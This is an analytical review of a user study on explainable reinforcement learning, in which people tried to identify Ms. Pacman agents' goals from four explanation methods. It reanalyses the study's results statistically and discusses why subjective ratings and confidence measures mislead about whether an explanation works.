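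TRD Summarisation addresses the limit of Q-values described at the start, that 6.3 could stand for several nearby dots or a distant blue ghost. It uses Temporal Reward Decomposition (TRD), which Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, illustrated with a drone that can fly up or down. The upper path leads to a treasure chest worth 4 points, and the lower one to four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the two Q-values are nearly the same, but their parts are very different:

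| Path | Now | 1 step ahead | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, to the chest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down, to the coins | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

The split is exact because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values. A Q-value can therefore be written as N separate expected rewards plus one term for everything later:

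$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^i r_{t+i}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=N}^{\infty}\gamma^i r_{t+i}\right]$$

A Q-value does not determine its parts, so the network has to learn them. With N = 40, it outputs 41 numbers for each action instead of one. Training compares the first number with the reward the agent receives. It compares each later number with γ times the preceding number in the network's prediction for the next state, because a reward three steps away now will be two steps away after the next move.

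Towers and colleagues retrained existing Atari agents to produce the longer output, so they did not have to train new ones from scratch. The retrained agents came close to the originals in both score and Q-values.

Participants saw the next 40 expected rewards as a chart, along with a short summary written by GPT-4o, a large language model. Someone who knows the reward functions should be able to tell the four goals apart from the chart:

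- An agent that eats dots gets a reward every two or three steps.
- An agent that eats energy pills and ghosts gets one every 20 to 30 steps, so the chart would show only one or two.
- An agent that survives expects +0.5 at every step.
- An agent that wants to lose a life expects −0.5 at every step until it dies.

In practice the patterns are less clear, because the agent cannot predict exactly when distant rewards will arrive and spreads them over several steps. The chart also leaves out much of the future reward that the agent expects. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a steady reward that never ends, about two thirds of the Q-value comes from rewards after the fortieth step.

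### How often people were right

The table gives the number of correct answers for each goal. Each goal received 97 to 102 answers per explanation, so the counts are close to percentages. Random guessing would give about 25 correct answers in each column.

| Explanation | Eat dots | Eat energy pills and ghosts | Survive | Lose a life | Total out of 400 | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
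| DSE | 41 | 69 | 58 | 45 | 213 | 53.0% |
| TRD Summarisation | 31 | 31 | 27 | 51 | 140 | 34.9% |
| OAD | 25 | 18 | 46 | 26 | 115 | 28.7% |
| SARFA | 27 | 21 | 27 | 16 | 91 | 22.5% |

The reported percentages differ from the counts by a fraction of a point, which makes no difference to the comparison.

DSE was the only explanation that did well on all four goals. With DSE, 44 of the 100 participants got at least three of their four questions right, compared with nine for TRD Summarisation, eight for OAD and five for SARFA. Random guessing would produce about five.

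People still found some of the videos ambiguous. They identified the dots agent correctly slightly less often than they mistook it for one that eats energy pills and ghosts. A few seconds of play can easily fit both goals, because an agent has to pass over dots to reach an energy pill.

DSE's success is not very surprising, because the clip shows the agent earning its rewards. A viewer who sees Ms. Pacman eat a pill and chase a blue ghost can infer the goal while knowing almost nothing about the network. Participants might have done equally well by watching the agent play on from the screen in question, but the study did not include that comparison. This may not matter to a developer who only needs to know the goal, but a viewer who wants to know *why* the agent made a particular move must mostly work that out from the video.

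The result for TRD Summarisation depends heavily on one goal, "lose a life", where accuracy was 50.5%. Accuracy on the other goals was much closer to chance. "Lose a life" is the only goal with negative rewards, so the sign of the rewards is enough to identify it. A participant who used only the sign and guessed among the other three goals would average 50%, getting all the "lose a life" questions right and a third of the rest. The actual average was 34.9%, so many participants missed even this clue. Towers suggests that they lacked the technical knowledge to connect a pattern of rewards with a goal, although the written summary was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

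OAD also did well on only one goal, with 46.5% on "survive", probably because participants favoured that answer. They also chose "survive" for about a third of the questions about the other three agents. The dots and survival agents had the same best action on five screens, but Towers doubted that this was enough to explain these answers. The other suggestion is that people prefer to believe an agent is trying to stay alive.

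SARFA had the lowest total, with its fewest correct answers (16) for the goal "lose a life". For every goal, participants chose at least one wrong answer more often than the right one, although differences this small could be due to chance.

Across all four explanations, participants answered 34.9% of the questions correctly on average, the same as for TRD Summarisation alone. Individual scores ranged from one to nine correct answers out of 16.

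### Time, practice and experience

Participants sped up from more than 30 seconds on the first question to around 15 on the last, but slowed down whenever a new explanation appeared. Their accuracy did not improve with practice (31.7% on the first question and 30.7% on the last), which is unsurprising because the survey never told them whether they were right. The lack of improvement also suggests that seeing one kind of explanation did not help them with the next.

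People who spent longer on the survey scored somewhat higher, with a correlation of 0.325 between time and accuracy. Most took between three and six minutes over the 16 questions, and almost everyone who took more than eight minutes scored above 35%. In a sample of 100 people, a correlation this large would arise by chance only about once in a thousand times. Towers calls it weak and concludes that no link can be drawn, which is too cautious. The link could mean that thinking longer helps, or that some people rushed through the survey and guessed. The correlation covers all four explanations, so it does not show that extra time helps people read SARFA maps. For SARFA alone, correct and incorrect answers took similar amounts of time.

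Experience made little difference:

| Experience | Participants | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Had studied or implemented AI | 39 | 33.0% |
| Had not | 61 | 36.2% |
| Knew Ms. Pacman well | 51 | 34.6% |
| Had played once or twice | 46 | 35.6% |
| Had never played | 3 | 31.3% |

Towers also tried to predict accuracy from all the recorded characteristics at once, including age, gender and education. The model explained 22% of the variation in accuracy between participants, but fitting that many characteristics to 100 people would explain about 13% by chance.

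These figures are limited evidence about experts. Participants who had studied AI may not have worked with reinforcement learning, and participants rated their own knowledge of the game. The figures also combine all four explanations, so they could hide an advantage for experts on the TRD charts, where technical knowledge should matter most. A developer who had trained Atari agents and used saliency maps for years might do better than any group in the table.

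### What participants wrote about the heat maps

Participants could leave a comment after each explanation, and eleven commented on SARFA. People who volunteer comments are not a random sample, but their comments help explain why the maps were hard to use.

Some participants found the task harder without movement. One wrote that the goal was "much harder to discern without movement or the wider context", and another that an image was harder to judge than a video. A third complained that the maps did not show the order of events, "just an average of all movements". Towers attributes this complaint to a known weakness of saliency maps, that they are static. But the participant also misunderstood the maps, because a SARFA map explains a single decision and is not an average of movements. At least one person therefore got through the comprehension questions with the wrong idea of what the map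 showed.

Other participants didn't know what the red areas meant. One was unsure whether the agent was marking "places to escape to" or objects of interest, such as ghosts and pills. Another said the maps could be read in several ways depending on where the ghosts were, and a third mentioned a map where the red area was on Ms. Pacman herself. These participants had noticed a gap in the method, since SARFA can give a threat and a target the same score.

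A few had more basic trouble. They found the pictures too small or the red areas hard to make out.

In their comments on OAD, several participants noted that the stated move was sometimes impossible because a wall was in the way. This problem also affects SARFA. A DQN agent gives a Q-value to every action, including moves into a wall, and one of these can have the highest value. SARFA explains the action with the highest Q-value, so its map can show what mattered for a move that Ms. Pacman could not make, and participants who saw only the map had no way of noticing this.

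One comment on DSE was about the agents themselves. The participant could not tell whether an agent was trying to avoid the ghosts but playing badly: "Did it intend to get eaten or did it just make a mistake?"

### Why people may have misread the maps

Towers and colleagues think participants answered wrongly because the features people consider important for a goal differ from those the network uses. They see the clearest sign of this in the goal "lose a life", which participants mistook for "eat dots" 37 times and identified correctly only 16 times.

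The explanation is plausible because networks trained on the same Breakout reward relied on different parts of the screen, as an earlier section described, so there is little reason to expect them to match a person's idea of what matters. But the experiment did not test this explanation, because the researchers did not ask participants which parts of the screen they expected each agent to use and so had nothing to compare with the maps. They also did not check whether the maps were faithful to these four agents.

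Agreement about features would not be enough in any case, because participants would still need to know which way the agent was going.

Two additions to the experiment would help separate these causes. Researchers could show some participants the SARFA map together with the agent's action. If accuracy rose well above that of OAD alone, the maps would contain usable information about the goal that people could not interpret without knowing the action. Researchers could also ask participants to mark what an agent with each goal should pay attention to, then check whether they do better on maps that match their marks.

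### What the researchers would change

Towers and colleagues list several improvements they would make if they ran the survey again:

- They would write clearer descriptions of the task and the explanations, because some participants found both confusing. Towers suggests testing them in a pilot study.
- They would ask more questions. Four per explanation is very few for judging an individual, so they suggest five or six, or dropping one explanation and asking ten to twelve about each of the others.
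- They would add attention checks throughout the survey to catch people who click through it without reading.
- They would train stronger agents, for up to 200 million steps, so that fewer moves look like mistakes.

Towers also proposes larger images and a warning that some stated moves may be blocked.

Most of these changes would make the scores more reliable, and clearer descriptions might raise them. They would probably help TRD Summarisation most, since its charts contain clear clues that participants missed. They would help SARFA less. Better instructions could prevent the mistake about averages, and larger pictures would make the red areas visible, but participants still wouldn't know whether a red ghost is a threat or a target.

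### Follow-up in 2026

No one appears to have repeated the experiment as of early December 2026. Towers had planned to propose a competition for NeurIPS 2025 in which researchers would submit explanation methods to be tested in a similar survey.

The closest successor takes a different approach. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, cite the study as one of the few that compare several methods on the same task, and propose to measure whether an explanation helps someone repair a broken agent. In their design, the repairer is a language model that writes code. It receives an agent with a deliberate fault and one explanation method, which it can use as often as it likes within a budget. The score is the share of the lost performance that it restores:

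$$\text{score} = \frac{P_{\text{repaired}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{broken}}}$$

Here *P* is the agent's performance, and the researchers limit the score to between 0 and 1. The main result for each method is how much better a repairer scores with its explanation than with none. The researchers expect that, for some fault, at least one method will make repairers do worse than with no explanation, because an accurate explanation can still direct attention to the wrong place. They plan to test saliency maps, among other methods.

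Some of the planned faults effectively give the agent a different goal. In one, the reward for a large treasure falls from 10 to 1.5, so the agent does better by staying near the small treasures. Finding that fault is similar to identifying an agent's goal, but the repairer can read the source code, including the reward function, while participants in the Ms. Pacman study could not. Rachum and colleagues have published the design but no results, and they warn that an explanation that helps a language model may not help a person.

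## Whether the scores differ from guessing

People who guess at random rarely score exactly 25%, so luck might explain a score below that, such as 22.5%, or above it, such as 28.7%. Towers and colleagues compare each score with 25% but do not test whether luck could explain the difference. The tests below are new calculations from their published counts.

Each explanation drew 400 answers. If every answer has an independent one-in-four chance of being right, the number of correct answers averages 100, with a standard deviation of

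$$\sqrt{400 \times 0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 8.7$$

Guessers would therefore score between 83 and 117 about 95% of the time. In the table, *z* is the number of standard deviations between a score and 100, and *p* is the probability that guessing would give a score at least that far from 100 in either direction.

| Explanation | Correct answers | z | p | 95% confidence interval for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
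| SARFA | 91 | −1.0 | 0.30 | 19–27% |
| OAD | 115 | 1.7 | 0.08 | 25–33% |
| TRD Summarisation | 140 | 4.6 | 0.000004 | 31–40% |
| DSE | 213 | 13.0 | below 0.000001 | 48–58% |

SARFA's score is within the range expected from guessing, so the study does not show that the maps made people do worse than chance. OAD's score is also within that range, though near the top. Luck is not a plausible explanation for the other two scores.

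Parts of the ranking of the explanations are uncertain. Towers writes in the thesis abstract that the two forward-looking explanations, DSE and TRD Summarisation, were "significantly more effective" than the two baselines, OAD and SARFA. This is clearly true of DSE. TRD Summarisation clearly beat SARFA, but its lead over OAD was only about 6 percentage points (p ≈ 0.06). OAD's lead over SARFA was about the same size (p ≈ 0.05).

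### Which goals people could recognise

According to the paper's abstract, "only one achieved greater than random accuracy for the tested goals". This seems to contradict the result for TRD Summarisation, but the discussion section clarifies that DSE was the only explanation to beat chance on all four goals.

A preference for one answer raises the score on that goal and lowers it on the others, so the score on a single goal can be misleading. A fairer test is whether participants chose a goal more often when it was correct than when another goal was correct. Each cell gives these two rates in that order.

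| Explanation | Eat dots | Eat energy pills and ghosts | Lose a life | Survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARFA | 26% / 29% | 21% / 28% | 16% / 20% | 27% / 27% |
| OAD | 25% / 29% | 18% / 14% | 26% / 20% | 46% / 33% |
| TRD Summarisation | 31% / 26% | 32% / 25% | 50% / 8% | 26% / 27% |
| DSE | 41% / 11% | 69% / 28% | 45% / 10% | 58% / 13% |

With DSE, the first figure is far higher than the second for every goal. With TRD Summarisation, this is true only of "lose a life", the one goal with negative rewards.

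The TRD charts helped many people tell negative rewards from positive ones, but there is no sign that they helped people tell the three positive goals apart. Participants answered 299 questions about agents with positive rewards and wrongly chose "lose a life" in 24 of them. In the other 275, they chose one of the three positive goals, and 89 of those choices (32%) were correct. Random guessing among three options would be correct about 33% of the time.

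People who saw OAD favoured "survive" whichever agent they were judging, so only the 13-point difference between the two figures for that answer can reflect information about the goal. That difference has a p-value of about 0.016 on its own, but it is the most striking of four such comparisons, and correcting for this raises the p-value to about 0.06.

Preferences also help explain SARFA's 16% on "lose a life". Participants rarely chose that goal after seeing a heat map, whichever agent had produced it.

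### Scores of individual participants

The average could be near 25% even if a small group understood the maps well. Each participant answered four questions per explanation, so someone guessing would have a 0.75⁴, or about 32%, chance of getting none right.

| Explanation | None correct | One or two correct | Three or four correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from guessing | 32 | 63 | 5 |
| SARFA | 33 | 62 | 5 |
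| OAD | 28 | 64 | 8 |
| TRD Summarisation | 13 | 78 | 9 |
| DSE | 9 | 47 | 44 |

The SARFA scores are almost exactly what we would expect from guessing. If ten of the 100 participants had been able to read the maps reliably, about 14 people would have scored three or four, because a few of the other 90 would have done so by luck. Two or three skilled readers could still have gone undetected.

The TRD figures fit the use of a single clue. Few people got nothing right, but few got more than two right either.

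### Whether people consistently mistook one goal for another

Towers and colleagues make a stronger claim about SARFA than that people failed to identify the goals. They write that participants "consistently misinterpret" the maps, taking each agent's goal for a particular different one. If so, the maps would carry information that people read wrongly, as in the earlier example of a reader who misunderstands what highlighted energy pills mean. The evidence is the *confusion matrix*, a table of how often people gave each answer for each true goal:

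| True goal | Chose dots | Chose pills and ghosts | Chose lose a life | Chose survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat dots | 27 | 30 | 23 | 22 |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | 25 | 21 | 20 | 33 |
| Lose a life | 37 | 22 | 16 | 25 |
| Survive | 23 | 33 | 16 | 27 |
| Total | 112 | 106 | 75 | 107 |

The most common answer is wrong in every row. "Pills and ghosts" leads the correct answer by only three for the dots agent and by six for the survival agent.

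This pattern would not be unusual if people were guessing. If each of the four answers is equally likely to be picked, the correct one has about a 75% chance of not being the most common in its row, and the chance of this happening in all four rows is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. With 100 guesses spread at random over four options, the most popular option gets about 30 on average. The leading answers here got 30, 33, 37 and 33.

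A chi-square test uses the whole table. It compares each count *O* with the count *E* that one would expect if people's answers had nothing to do with the agent's goal:

$$E = \frac{\text{row total} \times \text{column total}}{400} \qquad\qquad \chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E}$$

For example, there were 100 questions about the "lose a life" agent, and people chose "eat dots" 112 times in all, so the expected count is 28. The actual count was 37, which adds 81/28, or about 2.9, to the total. The column totals already reflect people's favourite answers, so a general reluctance to choose "lose a life" does not count as evidence of misreading.

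The chi-squared statistic over all 16 cells is 12.3. The table has nine degrees of freedom, so if people's answers were unrelated to the agent's goal, the statistic would average about 9 and would be at least 12.3 about 20% of the time. The data therefore do not establish that people consistently mistook one goal for another.

The 37 "eat dots" answers for the "lose a life" agent are the most suggestive result. If this cell had been chosen in advance, the p-value would be about 0.02. But Towers and colleagues singled it out after seeing the results, and chance could produce a deviation that large in at least one of the 16 cells up to a third of the time. A new study could predict this confusion in advance and test for it.

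If people had picked one particular wrong goal for each agent a third of the time and divided their remaining answers evenly, the chi-square test would have detected the pattern a little under 80% of the time. It would usually have missed a much weaker pattern.

The table also combines about 20 different maps in each row. If every reader took half of the survival agent's maps for "eat dots" and the other half for "lose a life", the readers of each map would all agree, but the row would show only two moderately popular wrong answers. Researchers could test for this kind of agreement by checking whether the five people who saw the same map agreed more often than people who saw different maps.

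The matrix for OAD looks different but leads to a similar conclusion:

| True goal | Chose dots | Chose pills and ghosts | Chose lose a life | Chose survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat dots | 25 | 12 | 24 | 41 |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | 32 | 18 | 18 | 30 |
| Lose a life | 30 | 17 | 26 | 27 |
| Survive | 24 | 12 | 18 | 46 |
| Total | 111 | 59 | 86 | 144 |

The correct answer is the most common choice in one row of four, which is the average expected from guessing. Participants chose "survive" more than twice as often as "pills and ghosts" overall, but a chi-square test gives no clear evidence that their answers depended on the agent's goal (χ² = 12.7, p ≈ 0.18). The same test gives 105 for TRD Summarisation and 209 for DSE, so it can detect a strong connection.

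### How large an effect the study could have missed

A result that is consistent with guessing does not prove that people were guessing, because a study can fail to find an effect either when there is none or when it collected too little data. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) calls treating such a result as proof of no effect one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science.

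With 400 answers, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference from guessing (25%) at the 0.05 threshold if true accuracy were about 31%. If true accuracy were 28%, the chance would be only about 29%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 1,700 answers per explanation. For a single goal, which has about 100 answers, true accuracy would have to be about 38% for an 80% chance of detection.

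Researchers normally do this calculation before recruiting anyone. In *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*, Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues (2025) recommend that every study justify its sample size, and that a study reporting no effect also test whether any effect it missed is too small to matter. Towers and colleagues do not explain why they chose 100 participants.

Tomek and colleagues describe a simple way to do the second test, called *equivalence testing*. Researchers first set limits within which a difference would have no practical importance. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and check whether it lies entirely within those limits. They should set the limits before seeing the data, which is no longer possible here, so the following limit is only an example. Suppose a difference of less than 5 percentage points does not matter, because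 a developer would get at most one more goal right in every 20.

- SARFA's 90% interval runs from 19.5% to 26.4%. It is well below the upper limit of 30% but extends slightly past the lower limit of 20%. The data therefore count strongly against a useful benefit from the maps, but they do not quite rule out harm.
- OAD's interval runs from about 25% to 33%. It includes both a negligible benefit and one that might matter, so the result is inconclusive.

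### Answers from the same person

The 400 answers for each explanation came from 100 people, and answers from one person tend to resemble each other. Because the survey drew the questions at random, this is less of a problem for the comparison with guessing. Someone who ignores the explanation and answers "survive" four times in a row still has about a one-in-four chance of being right each time. The same reasoning applies to the chi-square tests.

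The confidence intervals and the comparisons between explanations may be less certain than they appear, because each person gave more than one answer. If some people understand an explanation and others do not, 400 answers contain less information than one answer from each of 400 people. With a correlation of 0.1 between answers from the same person, SARFA's 95% interval would widen from 19–27% to about 18–28%.

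The published counts show little sign of such clustering for SARFA. If answers were independent, the variance in the number of correct answers per person would be 0.70. The actual variance was between about 0.66 and 0.87, depending on how many of the five best scorers got all four questions right.

A fuller analysis would also allow for some questions being easier than others. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of whether a conversational guide helps people interpret AI explanations, did this with a *mixed-effects model*. The model estimates a separate baseline for each participant and each question, so it does not treat several answers from one unusually able person, or to one easy question, as independent evidence. The researchers also calculated in advance that they needed 318 people for six conditions. Towers and colleagues have published their participants' anonymised answers, so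 anyone could fit a similar model without repeating the survey.

### The missing comparison group

The study had no comparison group without explanations, but this matters less for accuracy than usual. Every screen appeared with all four goals, so people without an explanation would score about 25% however well they knew the game.

Such a group would be more useful for interpreting the wrong answers. It would show whether people prefer "survive" even without being told the agent's next move, or whether something about the stated moves suggests survival. It would also show whether people avoid "lose a life" in general or only after seeing a heat map.

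A second group could see an explanation that contains no information about the agent. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments on image classifiers that used both kinds of comparison. People learned to predict a classifier's answers with an explanation, with no explanation, or with a map that highlighted visually conspicuous parts of the image without reference to the classifier. Each of the three datasets had 240 participants, and each person took part in only one condition. In Ms. Pacman, researchers could show people a different agent's SARFA map for the same screen. If people gave the same mix of answers as with the correct map, their answers would not depend on the map's information about the agent.

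Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) compared empty written explanations with useful ones in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*. Participants solved chess puzzles with recommended moves. One group read statements such as "This move is the most advantageous," which added nothing to the recommendation. Another read useful explanations, such as that the move attacked the king and a rook at once. Shymanski and colleagues argue that comparing an explanation with none is inadequate, because people are more satisfied with almost any explanation than with none. Goal identification has an advantage over satisfaction as a measure, because an empty explanation may please people but cannot raise their expected accuracy above 25%.

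### Inattention, weak agents and a single game

The survey had no attention checks, so inattentive guessing may have pulled every score towards 25% and hidden a benefit from SARFA. The DSE results limit how large that benefit could be. Even if attentive people had answered every DSE question correctly, at most about 62% of the DSE answers could have been random guesses. If the same share of SARFA answers were guesses, the top of SARFA's 95% interval would correspond to an accuracy of only about 31% among attentive people.

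This argument assumes that people paid as much attention to the heat maps as to the videos, which may not be true. Small images could also have hurt SARFA more, since its highlighted areas had to be visible on a still picture. The DSE results cannot rule out either problem.

The agents' imperfect play affected all four explanations, but perhaps not equally. DSE showed clips of an agent's own play, whereas the other three relied on what the network computed for a screen the agent might never have reached by itself. Part of DSE's lead could therefore come from weaknesses in the agents that better training would remove.

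The confidence intervals do not account for any of these problems. They describe how much the scores might vary with other answers to the same questions, not with other agents or games. The study used only one network for each of the four goals, and another four trained on the same rewards might produce maps that are easier or harder to read.

Towers also cautions that the results may not carry over to areas such as robotics or healthcare, where people might examine an explanation more carefully because mistakes have consequences. A study with experts could show how much careful, knowledgeable readers can learn from the maps. The caption of the thesis's accuracy table mentions an expert user, but the table has no score for one.

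## Why confidence and ratings do not show that an explanation works

Researchers can ask people whether an explanation helped them, or set a task that the explanation should help with and count the right answers. Opinions such as confidence, satisfaction and trust are *subjective* measures, while task scores are *objective*. (In *XRL-Bench*, however, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) call a measure objective only if it involves no people, so they would count goal identification as subjective.) Towers and colleagues collected opinions and scores from the same 100 people, so we can check whether the opinions would have led to the same conclusions as the scores.

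### Confidence in each answer

After each guess about an agent's goal, participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale. The table shows accuracy at each confidence level, with the number of answers in brackets.

| Confidence | DSE | TRD Summarisation | OAD | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unconfident | 80% (5) | 56% (16) | 56% (9) | 21% (14) |
| Unconfident | 31% (32) | 31% (72) | 29% (42) | 17% (83) |
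| Neutral | 49% (92) | 33% (132) | 29% (129) | 25% (115) |
| Confident | 56% (213) | 37% (149) | 30% (172) | 24% (143) |
| Very confident | 60% (58) | 35% (31) | 21% (48) | 24% (45) |

Participants felt confident or very confident about 188 of their 400 SARFA answers, and 24% of those were right, about what guessing would give. They were right on 17.5% of the 97 answers they felt unsure about, but with so few answers the gap could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.16).

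Ten of OAD's 48 "very confident" answers (20.8%) were right, whereas its average accuracy would have given about 14. This is weak evidence that the most confident people did worst. Towers and colleagues write that OAD's accuracy falls with each step up in confidence, but in their figures it falls clearly only at the first and last steps and is almost flat in between. The first drop is measured from only nine "very unconfident" answers.

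With DSE, confidence was worth something. Leaving aside the five "very unconfident" answers, accuracy rose at every step, from 31% to 60%. A test for a trend across all five levels gives p ≈ 0.03 for DSE, but 0.19 for OAD, 0.34 for SARFA and 0.96 for TRD Summarisation. (These are new calculations, and they treat all answers as independent.)

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with 200 people, who used highlighted stretches of a graph to predict how a simulated AI would classify it. The highlights overlapped with the part that determined the classification by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. In an exploratory analysis, people's ratings tracked their accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct. Outside an experiment, people rarely know whether an explanation is correct, so they cannot tell whether to trust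 their feeling that they understood it.

Towers and colleagues conclude that their participants were often highly overconfident. How overconfident they were depends on what they meant by "confident", because the scale attached no probabilities to its labels. If the word means "more likely right than wrong", more than half of the confident and very confident answers should have been correct. The share was well below that for SARFA (24%), OAD (28%) and TRD Summarisation (37%), but not for DSE (57%). Asking participants to give their confidence as a percentage would settle this.

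Towers also compared participants with each other and found a correlation of only 0.159 between their average confidence and their accuracy over all 16 questions. Confidence therefore accounts for about 2.5% of the variation in scores. With 100 participants, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.04 to 0.34.

However, participants varied little in ability, so there was little for confidence to predict. If all of them had been equally able, luck alone would have put about 95% of them between two and nine correct answers, and the actual range was one to nine. The accuracy of the confident SARFA answers is therefore stronger evidence against confidence as a measure than the weak correlation is.

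### Ratings of the four explanations

After four questions with the same explanation, participants rated their overall confidence, how easy it was to identify the goal and how well the explanation helped them understand it. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest).

| Explanation | Accuracy | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSE | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
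| TRD Summarisation | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| OAD | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| SARFA | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

DSE had the highest ratings and the highest accuracy, but the ratings predicted accuracy poorly for the other methods. OAD's rating for understanding was almost as high as DSE's, although people gave correct answers only about half as often with OAD. TRD Summarisation came second in accuracy but last in all three ratings. A researcher who had only the ratings would have discarded TRD Summarisation first and kept OAD.

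Individual ratings were no more reliable. Forty-six people said the SARFA maps had helped them mostly or completely understand the agent's goal, and 24% of their answers were right. With TRD Summarisation, the 32 people who said they understood little or nothing of the goal were right 42% of the time, compared with 32% for the 40 who said they understood most or all of it. That difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.07), but it is no evidence that people who gave higher ratings understood the goal better.

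Still, the low ratings for TRD Summarisation were partly right. Someone could find the charts baffling, report this honestly and still notice the minus signs that indicated "lose a life". The ratings did not reflect this one useful clue, but people got little else from the charts, which is hard to see from the overall accuracy alone.

Reported confidence also depends on when people are asked. Participants' confidence in their SARFA answers averaged 3.31 when they rated single answers, but 2.98 when they looked back on all four. Confidence dropped similarly for the other three explanations, even though nobody had told participants how they were doing.

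### A survey that used only ratings

In an earlier survey by Towers, which collected only opinions, 26 student volunteers judged five kinds of explanation for agents playing Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. Two were saliency maps: the blur-based maps of Greydanus and colleagues, and Grad-CAM, which builds a heat map from derivatives at an inner layer of the network. The other three, DSE, Skill Explanation and Plan Explanation, were videos. Skill Explanation showed an example of the *skill* (a recurring sequence of actions) that the agent appeared to be using, and Plan Explanation added a written description of that skill.

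The students rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with four statements: that they understood how the agent works, that the explanation had enough detail, that it was satisfying, and that they could use it to predict the agent's next action. Plan Explanation averaged 4.0, DSE 3.5 and Skill Explanation 3.3. Grad-CAM and the blur-based maps both averaged 2.5, slightly below neutral. When students compared a video with a saliency map for the same screen, they preferred the video 83.3% of the time on average.

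The published preference percentages for individual pairs of explanations are all multiples of one sixth, such as 17%, 67% and 83%. Twenty-six answers cannot produce those percentages, so some comparisons may be based on far fewer answers.

A survey like this can show which explanations a group of people likes and suggest ideas to test. For example, the students rated the saliency maps slightly lower for Seaquest, which few of them knew, than for the two familiar games. Towers suggests that readers need to know a game to see why an agent would focus on a particular object. But the survey cannot show that anyone understood an agent, because Towers asked the students to rate whether they could predict its next action, but not to predict it.

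A good rating could be misleading, as the two most elaborate videos show. They relied on an algorithm that divided the agents' play into skills, and Towers checked its results for one Breakout agent. On a scale from 0 to 1, examples of one skill had an average similarity of 0.60 to each other and 0.64 to examples of another skill, although examples of the same skill should be more alike. Some examples lasted a single action and others several hundred. The students still gave their highest ratings to the explanation that put such skills into words. Towers acknowledges the mismatch and concludes that the survey shows a preference for the videos, not that they are more effective.

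In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested whether ratings show when an explanation is empty. They asked 189 people to choose the best age to claim US Social Security payments in a series of invented cases. During practice, one group got useful explanations, another got empty ones and a third got none. All three groups then took a test without help.

People who had practised with useful explanations made smaller errors than those who had practised with empty ones (p = 0.0025), yet the two groups were about equally satisfied. The advantage over having no explanation was less certain, as it was significant for bonus payments (p = 0.036) but not for the size of errors (p = 0.07). In the chess study by Shymanski and colleagues, useful explanations also raised scores, but ratings did not differ significantly between any of the groups, including the one without explanations.

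### Tasks with a right answer

Many explanation methods are never tested in a user study. According to Towers and colleagues, only 16 of the 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning in a 2024 review by Milani and colleagues included one. Towers's own review found human studies in 14 of 43 papers. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) warns that explanations can be plausible without reflecting how the agent decides, and that any trust they create is then unfounded. Researchers who relied on satisfaction ratings would count that trust as a success.

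Gyevnar and Towers argue that an explanation has a purpose and an audience, so researchers should test whether it serves that purpose for those people. Ratings record only opinions, and they may depend heavily on who answers and how the question is worded, yet researchers often claim success based on them. Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to also measure *actionability*, which they define as an explanation's ability to affect or change human behaviour. It also matters whether the change is an improvement, because in the chess study of SARFA, the maps from two older methods made players solve fewer puzzles.

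They illustrate their proposed tasks with a small grid world in which a soldier protects villagers from skeletons.

| What people have to work out | Example | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's next action | The soldier moves north | Hard to set up with very many possible actions; may be easy to guess; reveals little about long-term behaviour |
| Its goal | Protect the villager | Needs several reward functions, each with a description and a trained agent |
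| Its sub-goal | Cross the nearest bridge | Nobody agrees on what counts as a sub-goal |
| What would change its action (a *counterfactual*) | Moving the villager three tiles closer | Finding the smallest change that would do it takes a lot of computation |

They also suggest timing people's answers, which is easy but gives very noisy data. They propose measuring how well teams of people and agents complete their tasks, though a team may succeed without using the explanation.

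A task is useless for evaluating an explanation that contains the answer. Almost everyone shown OAD would pass a test on the agent's next action, because OAD includes that action. Almost everyone would also pass the counterfactual task if shown an explanation that identifies which change would alter the agent's choice.

SARFA fits the counterfactual task best. Its score measures how much removing one thing from the screen changes the chosen action's value relative to the other actions, so researchers could show people a map and ask which of two objects, if removed, would make the agent act differently. Identifying the agent's goal requires a much longer inference, so we cannot conclude from SARFA's low accuracy on that task how it would do on a question closer to what it calculates.

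### What ratings are good for

Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to keep using ratings. People's opinions affect whether they will adopt an explanation. A developer who finds a chart baffling may stop looking at it, however much information it contains.

Researchers can also use ratings to detect false confidence if they measure accuracy too. An accuracy of 24% is less dangerous when people know they are guessing than when they feel sure, because a confident developer may act on the mistake. Gyevnar and Towers point out that an explanation that gives people strong but incorrect beliefs could leave them worse off than no explanation.

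Objective tests can also mislead. In the study by Baer and colleagues, some participants predicted the AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used. Their prediction scores alone would have suggested that they understood the AI. Opinions can help explain a poor score. Low ratings for TRD Summarisation, and comments from people who could not read the charts, led Towers to suspect that the survey had not explained the charts well enough.

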